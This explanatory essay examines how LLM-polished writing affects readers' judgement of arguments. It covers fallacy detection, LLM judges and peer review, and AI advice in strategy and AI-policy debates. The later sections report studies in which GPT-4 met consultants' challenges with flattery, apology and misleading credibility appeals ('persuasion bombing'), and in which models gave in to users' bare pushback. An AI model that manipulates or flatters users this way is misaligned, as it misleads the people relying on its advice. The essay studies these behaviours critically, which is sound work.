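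This seems to conflict with Nahar and colleagues' finding that readers judged fallacious comments far more kindly when they thought a human had written them. But in that experiment the labels hardly affected ratings of sound comments, and Gallegos and colleagues' messages were deliberately factual and logical, as PsyPost's *Slapping an AI-generated label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing* points out. The two results could both be right if labels matter mainly when the reasoning is bad. Gallegos and colleagues didn't test weak versions of their messages. They also collected their data in 2024, and attitudes to AI may have changed since.

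Labeling text as AI-assisted can even backfire. In an experiment described by The Debrief, disclosing AI involvement made correct information seem less credible and misinformation more credible. Zhang and colleagues' "Made with AI" banner seemed to do the reverse, though on only a few texts. Given these mixed results, labels are not a reliable way to make readers more discerning.

Labels are easy to add, but "AI-assisted" could mean that an LLM corrected punctuation or that it fabricated a survey. Readers would learn more from an attached copy of the author's rough draft. In Miletić and Falk's experiment, experts who saw polished passages beside the originals found the polished versions clearer but hardly more trustworthy.

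### Teaching people to recognise fallacies

Training is meant to give readers something to look for besides the quality of the prose. In *Learning about informal fallacies and the detection of fake news* (2023), Hruschka and Appel gave 116 people a half-hour lesson on either fallacies or fake news. A week later, the fallacy group was better than the other group at identifying fallacious arguments, but no better at telling real news from fake.

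People who learn about fallacies may start seeing them everywhere. Something similar seems to happen with games that teach people how misinformation works. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified inoculation interventions do not improve discrimination between true and fake news*, reanalysed five studies of two such games. When the true and false items were comparable, players became more likely to call any news false (a change in response bias) but no better at telling which news was false (sensitivity). News items aren't arguments, but teachers of fallacies should also check whether their students get better at telling weak arguments from sound ones or just call more arguments weak.

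An LLM can also teach people one at a time. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling the Root of Misinformation by Teaching Laypeople about Logical Fallacies*, built a tutor called LFTutor, which debates a fallacious passage with a learner who thinks it is sound. It divides the learner's reasoning into three parts, following the philosopher Stephen Toulmin: a claim, the grounds (the evidence for it) and a warrant (the assumption that links the two). LFTutor then picks one response per turn:

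1. If the learner asks what is wrong, it explains the flaw.
2. If the claim has no evidence, it asks for some.
3. If nothing connects the evidence to the claim, it challenges the hidden assumption.
4. If the argument is complete but flawed, it offers a rebuttal.

An ordinary chatbot does this badly because it gives in. Shi and colleagues tested GPT-4o as a tutor for simulated students. Given only a basic instruction, it held its position throughout in 9% of the dialogues, compared with 88% for LFTutor.

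Twenty people then debated passages from US presidential debates with both tutors. They rated LFTutor 4.15 out of 5 for helpfulness and the basic chatbot 3.35. But Shi and colleagues didn't test whether anyone got better at spotting fallacies afterwards. Every passage was supposed to be fallacious, so learners never practised recognising a sound argument. A tutor that sometimes defended a sound argument against a suspicious learner would teach that too.

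### An AI assistant for the reader

Training takes time, but a director can ask an LLM about a memo in seconds. *Hybrid Intelligence for Logical Fallacy Detection* (Kutepova and Al Khatib, 2025) compared people who looked for fallacies alone with people who had an AI assistant. The assistant improved detection, but both groups still struggled to recognise statements that contained no fallacy. People who know they are looking for fallacies may expect one in every statement, and an assistant with the same bias won't correct them.

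Some LLMs do seem to share it. For Singh (2026), in *Debiasing Logical Fallacy Detection for Real-World Robustness via Counterfactually Augmented Data*, the main concern was how often detectors flag good reasoning. Singh collected 300 arguments, mostly from Reddit, half of them sound. Many of the sound ones contained expressions like "experts say" or "therefore", which detectors tend to associate with fallacies. He put two questions to two older Llama models. One was the question a layperson might ask, whether the argument had a logical fallacy, yes or no. The other asked the model to classify the argument as valid or fallacious, with a brief definition of each:

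| Model and question | Fallacies caught | Sound arguments wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, yes or no | 100% | 74% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, valid or fallacious | 99% | 19% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, yes or no | 99% | 54% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, valid or fallacious | 98% | 9% |

With the yes-or-no question, the larger model caught every fallacy but also rejected three-quarters of the sound arguments. The second question made the models more lenient and also better at telling sound arguments from fallacies. The smaller model's d′, which measures that ability, rose from about 2.1 to 3.4, although the estimate depends on only two or three missed fallacies. A director who asks "What's wrong with this memo?" is therefore likely to get a worse answer than one who asks whether the evidence supports the conclusion and adds that it may.

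### Why detectors flag good arguments

Many fallacies are misuses of a reasonable pattern of argument. It makes sense to cite a climatologist about the climate, but not a talk-show host. A detector that has learned to recognise appeals to authority but not to check the authority's expertise will flag both.

Tests of fallacy detection rarely show whether a detector can tell a fallacy from a correct use of the same pattern of argument, according to Singh, Pathak and Singh (2026) in *Fallacy Benchmarks Measure Scheme Recognition, Not Fallacy Detection*. They sampled 183 supposedly non-fallacious texts from four collections, including *CoCoLoFa* and *MAFALDA*. Only three correctly used a pattern that one of the fallacies misuses. The rest were mostly other kinds of argument, or not arguments at all, so a detector could pass by recognising the pattern alone.

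Singh and colleagues therefore had an LLM write the missing arguments, each a sound counterpart to a fallacious comment, with the same topic and pattern of reasoning. Human judges checked 72 of them and accepted 67 as sound. A small model trained on the *CoCoLoFa* comments wrongly flagged 17% of that collection's own non-fallacious comments as fallacious, but 59% of the new arguments. Claude Sonnet 5, which had no such training, wrongly flagged 24% and 38% respectively.

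To check that the new arguments weren't simply harder, the researchers also wrote sound arguments on the same topics that used a different pattern. The trained model usually flagged these too, and 86% of the time it named the fallacy that misuses that pattern. It had learned to recognize the kind of argument, but not to judge whether the argument was sound. Such a detector might flag the scales memo even if the manager had consulted three hundred shops instead of three.

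These error rates can depend on how the question is asked. When the researchers asked a yes-or-no question instead of asking for the type of fallacy, Claude Sonnet 5 flagged the new arguments less often than the ordinary comments. The missing arguments are also a problem for research on human readers. Nahar and colleagues took their sound comments from *CoCoLoFa*, so some of their readers may have distinguished sound comments from fallacious ones by the kind of argument rather than its quality.

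LLMs can also miss fallacies when nobody asks about them. In *Beyond Detection*, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2026) put five older models into Chinese conversations where another character argued fallaciously. On average, the models' replies showed recognition of the fallacy in only 34% of scenarios, and they did worst when the characters were cooperating or accommodating each other. When asked directly whether a text was fallacious, the models averaged an F1 of 0.89. But the published scores are consistent with a test containing only fallacious texts, in which a model could score perfectly by always answering yes. Asking an LLM to polish a memo also starts a cooperative conversation, so a lack of criticism doesn't show that the memo's argument is sound.

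A manager who disputes an LLM's objection until the LLM withdraws it hasn't necessarily answered the objection, because fallacious arguments can sway LLMs. In *Truth or Sophistry?*, Shen, Yuan and colleagues (2026) used such arguments to challenge LLMs on factual questions over several rounds, and found that different models were vulnerable to different fallacies.

### Can LLM judges see past fluent reasoning?

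An LLM doesn't get tired or hurried, but fluent reasoning can still affect its verdict. Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, had LLMs judge answers to factual questions, with and without the reasoning that led to them. In one test, a small model called Qwen3-8B answered 500 questions and got only 23% right. The shares and d′ values below are calculated from the published results:

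| Judge and material | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, answer only | 84% | 50% | 1.02 |
| Qwen3-8B, answer and reasoning | 96% | 86% | 0.65 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, answer only | 91% | 29% | 1.88 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, answer and reasoning | 56% | 8% | 1.59 |

The weak judge accepted nearly everything once it had the reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.5 became much more selective, and its verdicts were correct 84% of the time instead of 76%. Tu and colleagues take this as a sign that strong judges can use the reasoning to find errors.

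The d′ values suggest that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher just because it rejected more answers. Most of the answers were wrong, so a judge could raise its score that way without judging any better. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also rejected many more right answers, and its ability to tell right from wrong, which d′ measures, did not improve. The falls in d′ are small enough to be due to chance.

Tu and colleagues also interrupted the reasoning with four true but irrelevant statements, such as how long the Earth takes to orbit the Sun. With these at the start, GPT-4o accepted 18% of the same answers, down from 49%. Good presentation misled strong judges too. When a more capable model, DeepSeek-V3.1, supplied the answers and the reasoning, all the judges accepted more wrong answers after reading the reasoning. Newer models may do better, but anyone using one as a judge should test it on both sound and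 unsound cases, not just count how many bad ones it rejects.

### Lenient reviews of weak papers

Scientific reviewers already use LLMs on a large scale. Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, analysed more than 125,000 paper-review pairs from three machine-learning conferences. They identified LLM-assisted reviews by their wording, much as Kusumegi and colleagues did for papers, but with a threshold of 15%.

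At ICLR, LLM-assisted reviews gave weak papers higher scores than other reviews did, and LLM-assisted papers were more common among weak submissions. This helps explain why LLM-assisted reviews seemed to favour LLM-assisted papers, scoring them 0.63 points higher than other reviews did on a ten-point scale, compared with 0.25 points higher for other papers. Sharma and colleagues used one randomly chosen human review to gauge each paper's quality, then compared the scores in the remaining reviews. LLM-assisted reviews scored the weakest papers 0.4 to 0.5 points higher, but there was no gap for strong papers, so LLM-assisted reviews separated good papers from bad ones less sharply.

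The reviewers chose whether to use an LLM, and those who did may have been less careful to begin with. To see what an LLM does alone, Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4o write whole reviews. It gave almost every paper a 6 or a 7, whatever the paper's quality, so the reviewers who used LLMs must have added some judgement of their own.

GPT-4o was stricter than the conference when it was given the existing reviews of 230 papers and asked for final decisions. It accepted only 44, all of which were among the 107 that the conference had accepted. A model that is too lenient at one task can therefore be too strict at another. Presentation alone can also raise the scores that AI reviewers give.

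A score from an LLM is weak evidence about an argument. A specific objection is more useful because the reader can check it. If the LLM objects that a memo's argument rests on three shops, for example, the reader can look at the memo to see whether it does.

### Restating the argument

A reader can also remove the prose and judge what remains. The opening section did this to show what was wrong with the scales memo. Toulmin's three parts turn it into a routine that works on an unfamiliar text. Applied to the polished memo, with a question for each part, the routine gives:

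| Part | Plain restatement | Question to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Poland is our best market. | Best in sales, profit or growth? |
| Grounds | Three Polish shops want to order again. | Who chose these three, and how much do they want? |
| Warrant | Three shops show what the whole market will do, and that it will beat the others. | How many shops sell our scales there, and what do shops elsewhere want? |

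The restatement also shows that the memo's smooth wording hides a second argument in "and we should concentrate our investment there". Even if Poland is the best market, it doesn't follow that the firm should invest there. Polish shops may be reordering without any extra spending, while the same money could open a new market elsewhere. This step needs its own warrant, that investment pays off most where sales are already strongest, and the memo contains no support for it.

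Specialists in argumentation have drawn up "critical questions" for many common patterns of reasoning. For an appeal to an expert, a reader asks whether the person is an expert in the relevant field. For a generalisation, she asks whether the sample is large and varied enough. A sound argument can pass these tests. For example, a survey of three hundred well-chosen shops would pass the one about the sample. This method is therefore less likely than a list of fallacies to make readers reject everything.

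The best evidence comes from teaching people to draw argument maps, diagrams that show which premises support which conclusions. *Improving analytical reasoning and argument understanding* (Cullen, Fan and colleagues, 2018) reports on a 12-week university seminar in which students mapped arguments from philosophy papers and got weekly feedback. They improved 0.71 standard deviations more than other students on the logical reasoning part of the US law school admission test. That part is multiple choice, so they couldn't have gained marks just by becoming more suspicious. But the researchers did not randomly assign students to the seminar, and some of the benefit may have come from the feedback rather than the mapping.

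Results from a long course show the effects of practice, but they don't establish whether a ready-made map helps a busy reader. There seems to be no experiment in which people judged the same arguments, some sound and some weak, as polished prose and as bare lists of premises. It would be easy to add such lists to the experiment on polish described earlier. If polish makes readers worse at telling sound arguments from weak ones, this addition would show whether removing the prose restores that ability.

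Software can help readers separate an argument from its prose. *DISPUTool 3.0* (Goffredo, Dore and colleagues, 2025) presents a web application that identifies the parts of arguments in political debates, flags fallacies and suggests repairs. Repairs are useful to an author, but they may lead a reader to judge a better argument than the one she received. A plain summary, like a rewrite, can also drop the number three, and the resulting list then looks more rigorous than the memo while containing less information. The restatement should therefore keep every number and qualification, and mark anything the author left unsaid.

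Restating an argument takes several minutes for a short memo and much longer for a report, so it is best kept for arguments that a decision depends on. It also can't show whether the premises are true or recover a detail that an earlier rewrite deleted. The reader has to go back to the evidence or the author for those.

### Questioning the author

Authors who have thought an argument through should find it easier to explain than authors who have only approved an LLM's draft. Asking for an explanation might therefore restore some of the evidence of careful thought that good writing used to provide.

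The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, requires every submission to its 2027 meeting to include a video in which an author explains the work. Authors may submit at most five papers, and the submissions are public and carry their names. Both authors and reviewers may use AI. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), the program committee says that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them, and that it wants authors to show that they do understand.

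The rules are an experiment, and their effect is not yet known. The public list had 1,665 submissions in November 2026, about twice as many as in earlier years, so requiring a video hasn't kept the numbers down, though there might have been even more without the rules. The count also doesn't measure whether the videos help reviewers choose better papers.

A video has some weaknesses as a test. An author can read out a script that an LLM wrote, and reviewers can't interrupt a recording to ask why a step follows. Confident speakers may impress reviewers as confident writers used to. Researchers who benefited from AI help with their English may lose some of that benefit when they have to speak. Publishing names also lets reviewers rely on an author's reputation, which could hurt newcomers.

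Live questions would be harder to prepare for, but they take both people's time, and a conference with 1,665 submissions could hardly interview everyone. A director with one memo can phone the manager who wrote it. He may understand his argument perfectly and still be wrong, so explaining it well isn't enough. She needs to ask about what the memo may have left out, starting with how many shops he spoke to.

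## How far should AI-written arguments be relied on in strategy debates?

Readers in a strategy debate have more reason to be wary of AI-written arguments than people who can check the result. Disputes over a long-term course of action usually depend on questions that can't be checked when the decision is made, so readers have to judge each side by how plausible it seems. If a manager recommends expanding into Poland rather than Portugal, he can tell his director how many shops he spoke to, but not whether Poland will still be a good market in five years. If the firm goes to Poland, she will never learn how it would have done in Portugal. How wary readers should be depends on the task, since asking an LLM for objections is fairly safe but letting it choose between two strategies is not.

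### Why are strategy debates so hard to settle?

Strategic decisions in business include entering a new market or funding long-term research. *How Well Can AI Do Strategy?* (Allen and McDonald, 2026) describes them as unusually difficult because their parts affect one another, a lot is at stake, and the firm can't fully reverse its commitments. Feedback also comes late and is hard to interpret, and there are few precedents or rules to go by.

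Mathematics is at the opposite extreme. A mathematician can write a proof in a formal language and have a program, called a proof assistant, check that every step follows from the axioms and earlier results. How well the proof is written doesn't affect the check, so fluent writing gives an LLM no advantage. People still have to make sure that the formal statement means what they intended.

No program can verify a claim like "we should enter the Polish market", because people who disagree about it mostly disagree about the premises. Debates about AI safety and governance are even harder to settle. Whether governments should license the most capable models, or whether a company that fears advanced AI should build it anyway so that less careful companies don't get there first, depends on how governments, companies and future AI systems will behave in situations that have never occurred. If a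 country passes a licensing law and no disaster follows, supporters can credit the law and opponents can say there was never any danger.

People learn slowly even from clear results. Suppose an adviser's recommendations succeed 60% of the time, and a coin toss would succeed 50% of the time. A firm would need about 190 decisions with clear results to have an 80% chance of showing that the adviser is better than the coin. It may make only a handful of such decisions in a decade, and by then its AI adviser will have gone through many versions.

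Readers can ask whether an argument's premises support its conclusion before they know how the decision will turn out. The result, good or bad, doesn't prove whether the argument was sound.

### A memo that depends on a hidden premise

Suppose a foundation that funds work on AI safety is considering a public campaign for a licensing law. One of its staff gives an LLM some rough notes and gets this memo:

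> Our partners have built trusted relationships with two leading AI companies. A public campaign for licensing would put those relationships at risk while the evidence of danger is still developing. We should therefore preserve our options by prioritising private engagement now and launching the campaign in two years, when our case will be stronger.

The premises in the first two sentences may all be true, but the memo's conclusion also depends on an unsupported assumption that a campaign could still succeed in two years. By then the companies may be too powerful to regulate, or a government that opposes licensing may be in office.

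Some invented numbers show how much depends on this. Suppose a campaign has a 30% chance of getting the law passed now, and stronger evidence would raise that to 40% in two years if the opportunity still exists. Call the probability that it still exists *p*. If only the chance of passing the law matters, waiting is better when

0.40 × *p* > 0.30

which means that *p* must be above 75%. If *p* is only 60%, waiting lowers the chance of a law from 30% to 24%. The relationships with the companies are also worth something, which is a reason to accept a lower *p*. Two more years without a law may do harm, which is a reason to demand a higher one. The memo gives no reason to think that *p* is 90% rather than 50%.

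Its last sentence, "This sequencing preserves our options", makes the problem harder to see because it presents the hidden premise as an established advantage of the plan. If the notes said "hopefully we can still do the campaign later", the LLM has removed "hopefully", the word most likely to make a board member question the premise.

The outcome won't settle the question either. If the foundation waits and the law fails, an immediate campaign might have failed too, since it had a 70% chance of failure.

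### What happened when consultants questioned GPT-4?

A board member who doubts the memo could question the LLM about it, but she might just get a longer defence of the memo. Steven Randazzo, Kate Kellogg and colleagues studied how Boston Consulting Group consultants tried to check GPT-4's advice on which clothing brand a company should invest in. On this case, GPT-4's help made consultants' notes more persuasive but less often right.

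Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* describes three stages of what the researchers call "persuasion bombing". When consultants asked for clarification or questioned the recommendation, GPT-4 first produced more statistics and other information to support it. If they pressed further, it apologised, flattered them and assured them of its effort, but kept its conclusion. If they still weren't satisfied, it used a wider range of appeals to its own credibility, to logic and to its rapport with them. In one reply, it apologised for the confusion and then suggested that the user had not provided any financial data.

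Accounts of the study give different numbers of participants. Walsh mentions 72 consultants who tried to validate GPT-4's output, while Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, gives 244. In the original experiment, 244 consultants worked on this case with GPT-4, so the 72 are probably those who tried to check its answers. The 4,339 prompts the researchers logged also suggest this. That is about 18 each for 244 people, but 72 people would have had to write about 60 each, which is a lot for a task that took people with GPT-4 about half an hour.

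If the 72 consultants selected themselves by challenging GPT-4, they may have differed from their colleagues in other ways. The longer they kept asking, the more chances GPT-4 had to try new tactics, so some widening of its range is to be expected. The three stages also describe how GPT-4 argued, not how often it changed a consultant's mind.

Downes (2026), who writes about learning and technology, objects that the model dates from 2023 and doubts that the case has a correct answer. He adds that a business student might also defend an approach against a professor's judgement, and that LLMs are designed to respond as people do when told to validate an answer.

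His doubt about the correct answer is the weakest of these objections. The designers built a right answer into the case, and most consultants without AI found it. A persistent AI adviser is more of a problem on the many real strategic questions that lack an agreed answer, because nobody can show that the adviser is wrong.

The point about defending a view is stronger. Someone who asks for a justification is asking for a defence, and it is proper to defend a view with accurate figures. Calling this manipulation implies an intention that a record of the conversation can't establish. But praise and apologies are not reasons to choose a brand, and an honest adviser sometimes has to admit that an objection is right. A board member reading a long reply should therefore look for a new reason that she can check.

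The researchers recommend checking facts outside the chat, asking the LLM for neutral, academic answers, and having a second LLM criticise the first one's output. Checking facts outside the chat is the most reliable, because the other two depend on an LLM and LLM judges have their own faults.

Asking narrower questions may also help. A companion study, described by Walsh in *3 ways to use AI*, sorted the 244 consultants by how they worked. About 60% went back and forth with GPT-4 throughout the task, and 27% handed nearly all of it to GPT-4. The other 14% kept control and asked specific questions, such as the formula for a growth rate. This last group recommended the right brand most often, and their notes were about as persuasive as those of the consultants who went back and forth. They chose this way of working, though, so they may have been better at the task to begin with.

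### Do newer models still defend their answers?

Newer models often respond agreeably to a challenge while keeping their original answer. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026), simulated users challenged 14 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, with remarks such as "That's completely false" or "Your reasoning is flawed". The models apologised, praised the user or otherwise sided with them in 85% of the 32,340 replies, but kept their original claim unchanged in 65%. When they explicitly apologised, they kept the claim 59% of the time.

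This resembles the second stage of persuasion bombing, but it isn't necessarily a fault. The challenges contained no evidence, so a model that had given a correct answer was right to keep it. Alnasser and colleagues described the replies but did not judge which ones were appropriate. The models also differed widely. GPT-5.2 abandoned its claim in 0.8% of replies, while a small DeepSeek model did so in 40%.

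Models can also have the opposite fault of giving in too easily. Alnasser and colleagues cite an earlier study in which models reversed about 46% of their answers when users simply asked whether they were sure. In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026), models became more likely to adopt the user's side of a debate over ten rounds of rebuttal. However, *Conduct Under Pressure* (2026) compared sixty models and found that newer ones hold their position more often.

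How much a model is allowed to write can also matter. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) found that challenging a model without giving it new information could help it correct itself if it had room to reason in its reply.

None of these tests used a long business case, so Downes is right that the results with GPT-4 may not apply to current models. But they show that a board member can't judge her objection by whether the LLM agrees with it, since a model may accept a bad objection or reject a good one. She may learn more by starting a new conversation and asking what would have to be true for an immediate campaign to be the better choice.

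### Which strategies do LLMs recommend?

An LLM's first recommendation may reflect fashion more than the facts of the case. In *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got “Trendslop” in Return*, Romasanta, Thomas and Levina (2026) gave seven LLMs a series of choices between two business strategies, such as competing through a distinctive product or through low costs, and asked each model 50 times. Nearly all the models strongly favoured distinctive products over low costs, using AI to assist workers over replacing them, and the long term over the short term.

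The researchers then tried to shift these preferences in GPT-5 by changing the wording, asking for pros and cons, or promising a reward. Across more than 15,000 trials, the preferences for distinctive products and for assisting workers changed by less than 2%. The other answers changed more, but mainly because of the order of the options. Reversing the order made the favoured answer 19% less likely. Adding details about the company, which ought to matter far more, shifted answers by only 11% on average.

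Recommending distinctive products could be good advice for most firms, and these questions had no known right answers, so the preference isn't a mistake in itself. The article likens LLMs to junior consultants but gives no figures for how consultants would answer. The effect of order is a more serious problem because it has nothing to do with the company. An LLM can describe a firm's circumstances in detail and still give the advice it would give almost any firm.

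When GPT-5 didn't have to choose between two options, it often recommended both. Romasanta and colleagues call this the "hybrid trap", because a firm that pursues low costs and a distinctive product at once may achieve neither. The foundation's memo has a similar appeal, since it promises private influence now and a public campaign later. A firm or a foundation can sometimes do both, but it needs an argument for that, not just a balanced tone.

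Allen and McDonald tested 34 LLMs on decisions with consequences, using a teaching simulation called Back Bay Battery, and compared their results with past results from 249 business students. The player runs a battery company for eight periods and divides its research budget between an established technology, which brings in about 80% of revenue at first, and a new one.

Some smaller reasoning models from early 2025, such as o3-mini, beat the students' average. More advanced models from later that year, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, fell below it. These later models made large profits from the established technology but invested too little in the new one. Newer models have since replaced all of these, so the ranking is out of date.

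This seems to conflict with the preference for the long term that Romasanta and colleagues found. One possible explanation is that an LLM gives up nothing by favouring the long term in a one-line choice, but has to give up visible profits to do so in the simulation. An LLM's written recommendations may therefore be a poor guide to how it would manage a budget.

The simulation also shows that strategy is hard to score, because the winner depends on which results matter most to the firm. Allen and McDonald combined total profit, total revenue and the new technology's final revenue into one score. The later models would have looked much better on profit alone, and a firm that badly needs cash might reasonably prefer those models' strategy.

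### Who can judge an argument that no experiment can test?

Researchers usually resort to expert opinion. Allen and McDonald summarise several such studies. In one, evaluators rated business plans 0.14 standard deviations higher after GPT-3.5 had edited them. Professional editing raised economists' ratings of papers by slightly more. In another, judges rated AI-generated business ideas above human ones.

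Other studies tested LLMs as judges. GPT-3.5's ratings of start-up strategies correlated at 0.52 with experts' ratings. Doshi and colleagues had groups of LLMs compare 60 business models in pairs. Individual verdicts were often inconsistent and biased, but the combined rankings resembled those of human experts.

An LLM's agreement with experts is only useful if the experts are right. If they reward good presentation, an LLM that does the same will agree with them and seem accurate.

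This problem is severe in conceptual research on AI safety. Researchers ask, for example, what it would mean for an AI system to have goals of its own, or whether a system could behave well in training and badly afterwards. Experiments can test parts of the second question on current models. People have to argue about whether the results hold for much more capable systems, and readers have only the arguments to judge.

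An LLM can imitate the form of a strategy argument very well. Moderators of the EA Forum, a site for the effective altruism movement, which tries to find the best ways of doing good, say they have seen many examples. *EA Forum LLM-use policy* (Tremlett and Francis, 2026) describes posts that look worth reading but contain no ideas, or only a couple of bullet points' worth. Readers find this out only after spending time on the post, whereas an empty post in clumsy English is easier to dismiss.

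Some checks are still possible without an experiment:

- **Look for a prediction.** The foundation's memo implies that the evidence of danger will grow over the next two years. The board can ask what evidence it expects, and by when.
- **Try the same argument on a past case.** If the memo's reasoning would have told every successful campaign in history to wait, something is wrong with it.
- **Compare independent judgements.** If several experts read an argument separately and disagree widely about its quality, one expert's high rating shows little.

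An argument that passes all three can still be wrong. The checks are most useful for finding weak arguments quickly.

### What do forums require of AI-written posts?

People debate AI strategy on the EA Forum and on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning that hosts much of the discussion of AI risk. Both forums changed their rules on AI-written posts in 2026.

LessWrong requires authors to put LLM output in marked blocks that name the model. The rule covers LLM-written text that a person edited and human-written text that an LLM substantially revised. Light editing is exempt, and so are facts and arguments that an author found with an LLM's help but put into their own words. A moderator explained that changing a few scattered sentences counts as light editing, but rewriting several in a row does not. The site automatically rejects posts if a detector finds too much AI text outside the blocks.

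The moderators' main reason is that a post is a kind of testimony. Readers want to know what the author thinks, and may ask why she is so confident of a claim. She would be giving them a bad answer if she said that she didn't write the sentence and, on rereading it, isn't confident at all. The moderators also say that LLM editing often changes the meaning by rephrasing and adding qualifiers, and that authors tend to miss the changes because the style makes them skim.

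This reason is particularly strong in strategy debates, because an author's confidence is part of the evidence when nobody can test the claim. If someone with ten years' experience of AI policy writes that a law "might" pass, readers learn something about the law's chances from that word, but they learn much less if an LLM chose it. In a comment on the EA Forum's policy, Owen Cotton-Barratt wrote that he finds LLMs least helpful when he needs to convey exactly how he regards his claims.

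The EA Forum is less strict. Its first policy, in May 2026, asked authors to disclose AI writing themselves. Some disclosed more than they needed to, while others submitted low-effort AI posts and claimed to have edited them substantially. Since July, the forum has used the detector Pangram to label posts as partly, mostly or almost entirely AI-written. Tremlett and Francis rejected a ban because some authors find LLMs very helpful for getting their ideas across and some readers don't mind.

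Several users think such rules target the wrong thing. On the EA Forum, Brad West pointed out that one person can copy an AI's faulty reasoning in their own words, while another checks every step and lets the AI do the wording. A rule about wording penalises the person who checked the reasoning and misses the one who copied it. Nick Laing replied that he wants to know when he is talking to a person, and that readers will sort good research from bad by voting. But voting can only do this if readers recognise weak arguments, and polished prose may make that harder.

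The AI safety researcher Neel Nanda told LessWrong's moderators that LLMs had helped substantially with several of his widely read posts, and that labels might have led readers to dismiss them. The moderators replied that the posts were fine, partly because their detector had found no AI text in them. So in practice, whether a post needs a label depends a good deal on whether it sounds like an LLM. Labels can help readers decide what to read and whom to question, but an unlabelled post may still contain an LLM's argument.

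### Which jobs should an LLM do?

There is a good case for using LLMs in these debates. A policy analyst who writes poor English may know more about her government than anyone on the forum, and Brad West argues that some contributions would never appear without AI help. Critics have limited time, and an author can get objections from an LLM in a minute instead of waiting weeks for a colleague's. An LLM can also write a competent defence of an unpopular position if no skilled writer is available to do so. The value of this help depends on what the author asks the LLM to do.

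**Using AI to edit one's own argument** carries a moderate risk, which the author can reduce by comparing the edited version with the original. In a strategy memo, she should check every number and every word that shows how sure she is, such as "hopefully" or "probably". The EA Forum recommends LLMs for correcting non-native speakers' grammar, which gives these writers much of the benefit without a full rewrite.

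**Finding objections** is the safest of these uses, because the author can assess each objection before acting on it. Romasanta and colleagues suggest asking for the strongest case for the option that LLMs tend not to recommend. The foundation could ask for the best argument for campaigning now, and a good answer would probably mention the risk that the opportunity will disappear. Dismissing a bad objection takes only a few minutes. The greater danger is that the author treats the list as complete, since an LLM that favors popular ideas may miss an objection that few people have made.

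**Drafting a case** is riskier. The LLM may supply premises the author has never examined, and the memo may persuade her as well as her readers. If the board wants AI-drafted arguments, it should get one for each side, at the same length and with the same instructions, so that neither side gains from having the better writer. The LLM may still argue better for an option it is biased toward, so a supporter of each option should correct the case for it.

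An LLM deserves the least trust when **deciding between cases**. If the board asks about the foundation's choice, the LLM may give *p* as 80%, just enough to favour waiting. The board has no way to check that figure, and a small error would reverse the decision. If the board wants the LLM's opinion anyway, it should write down its own estimate first, then ask the question in two separate conversations with the options in opposite orders. If the recommendation changes, the board should ignore it. On AI policy, the model's developer may also have a stake in the answer. That doesn't prove the advice is biased, but a board would want to know if a human consultant had a similar stake.

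An LLM could earn more trust by forecasting events that people can check. Suppose it has estimated the chances of hundreds of bills passing, and about 80% of those it rated at 80% have passed. The board would then have some reason to take its estimate for the licensing law seriously, however well or badly the LLM explained that estimate. Such a record would be less useful for judging an estimate of *p*, which depends on politics two years away, and almost no use for deciding how much the foundation should value its relationships with the companies.
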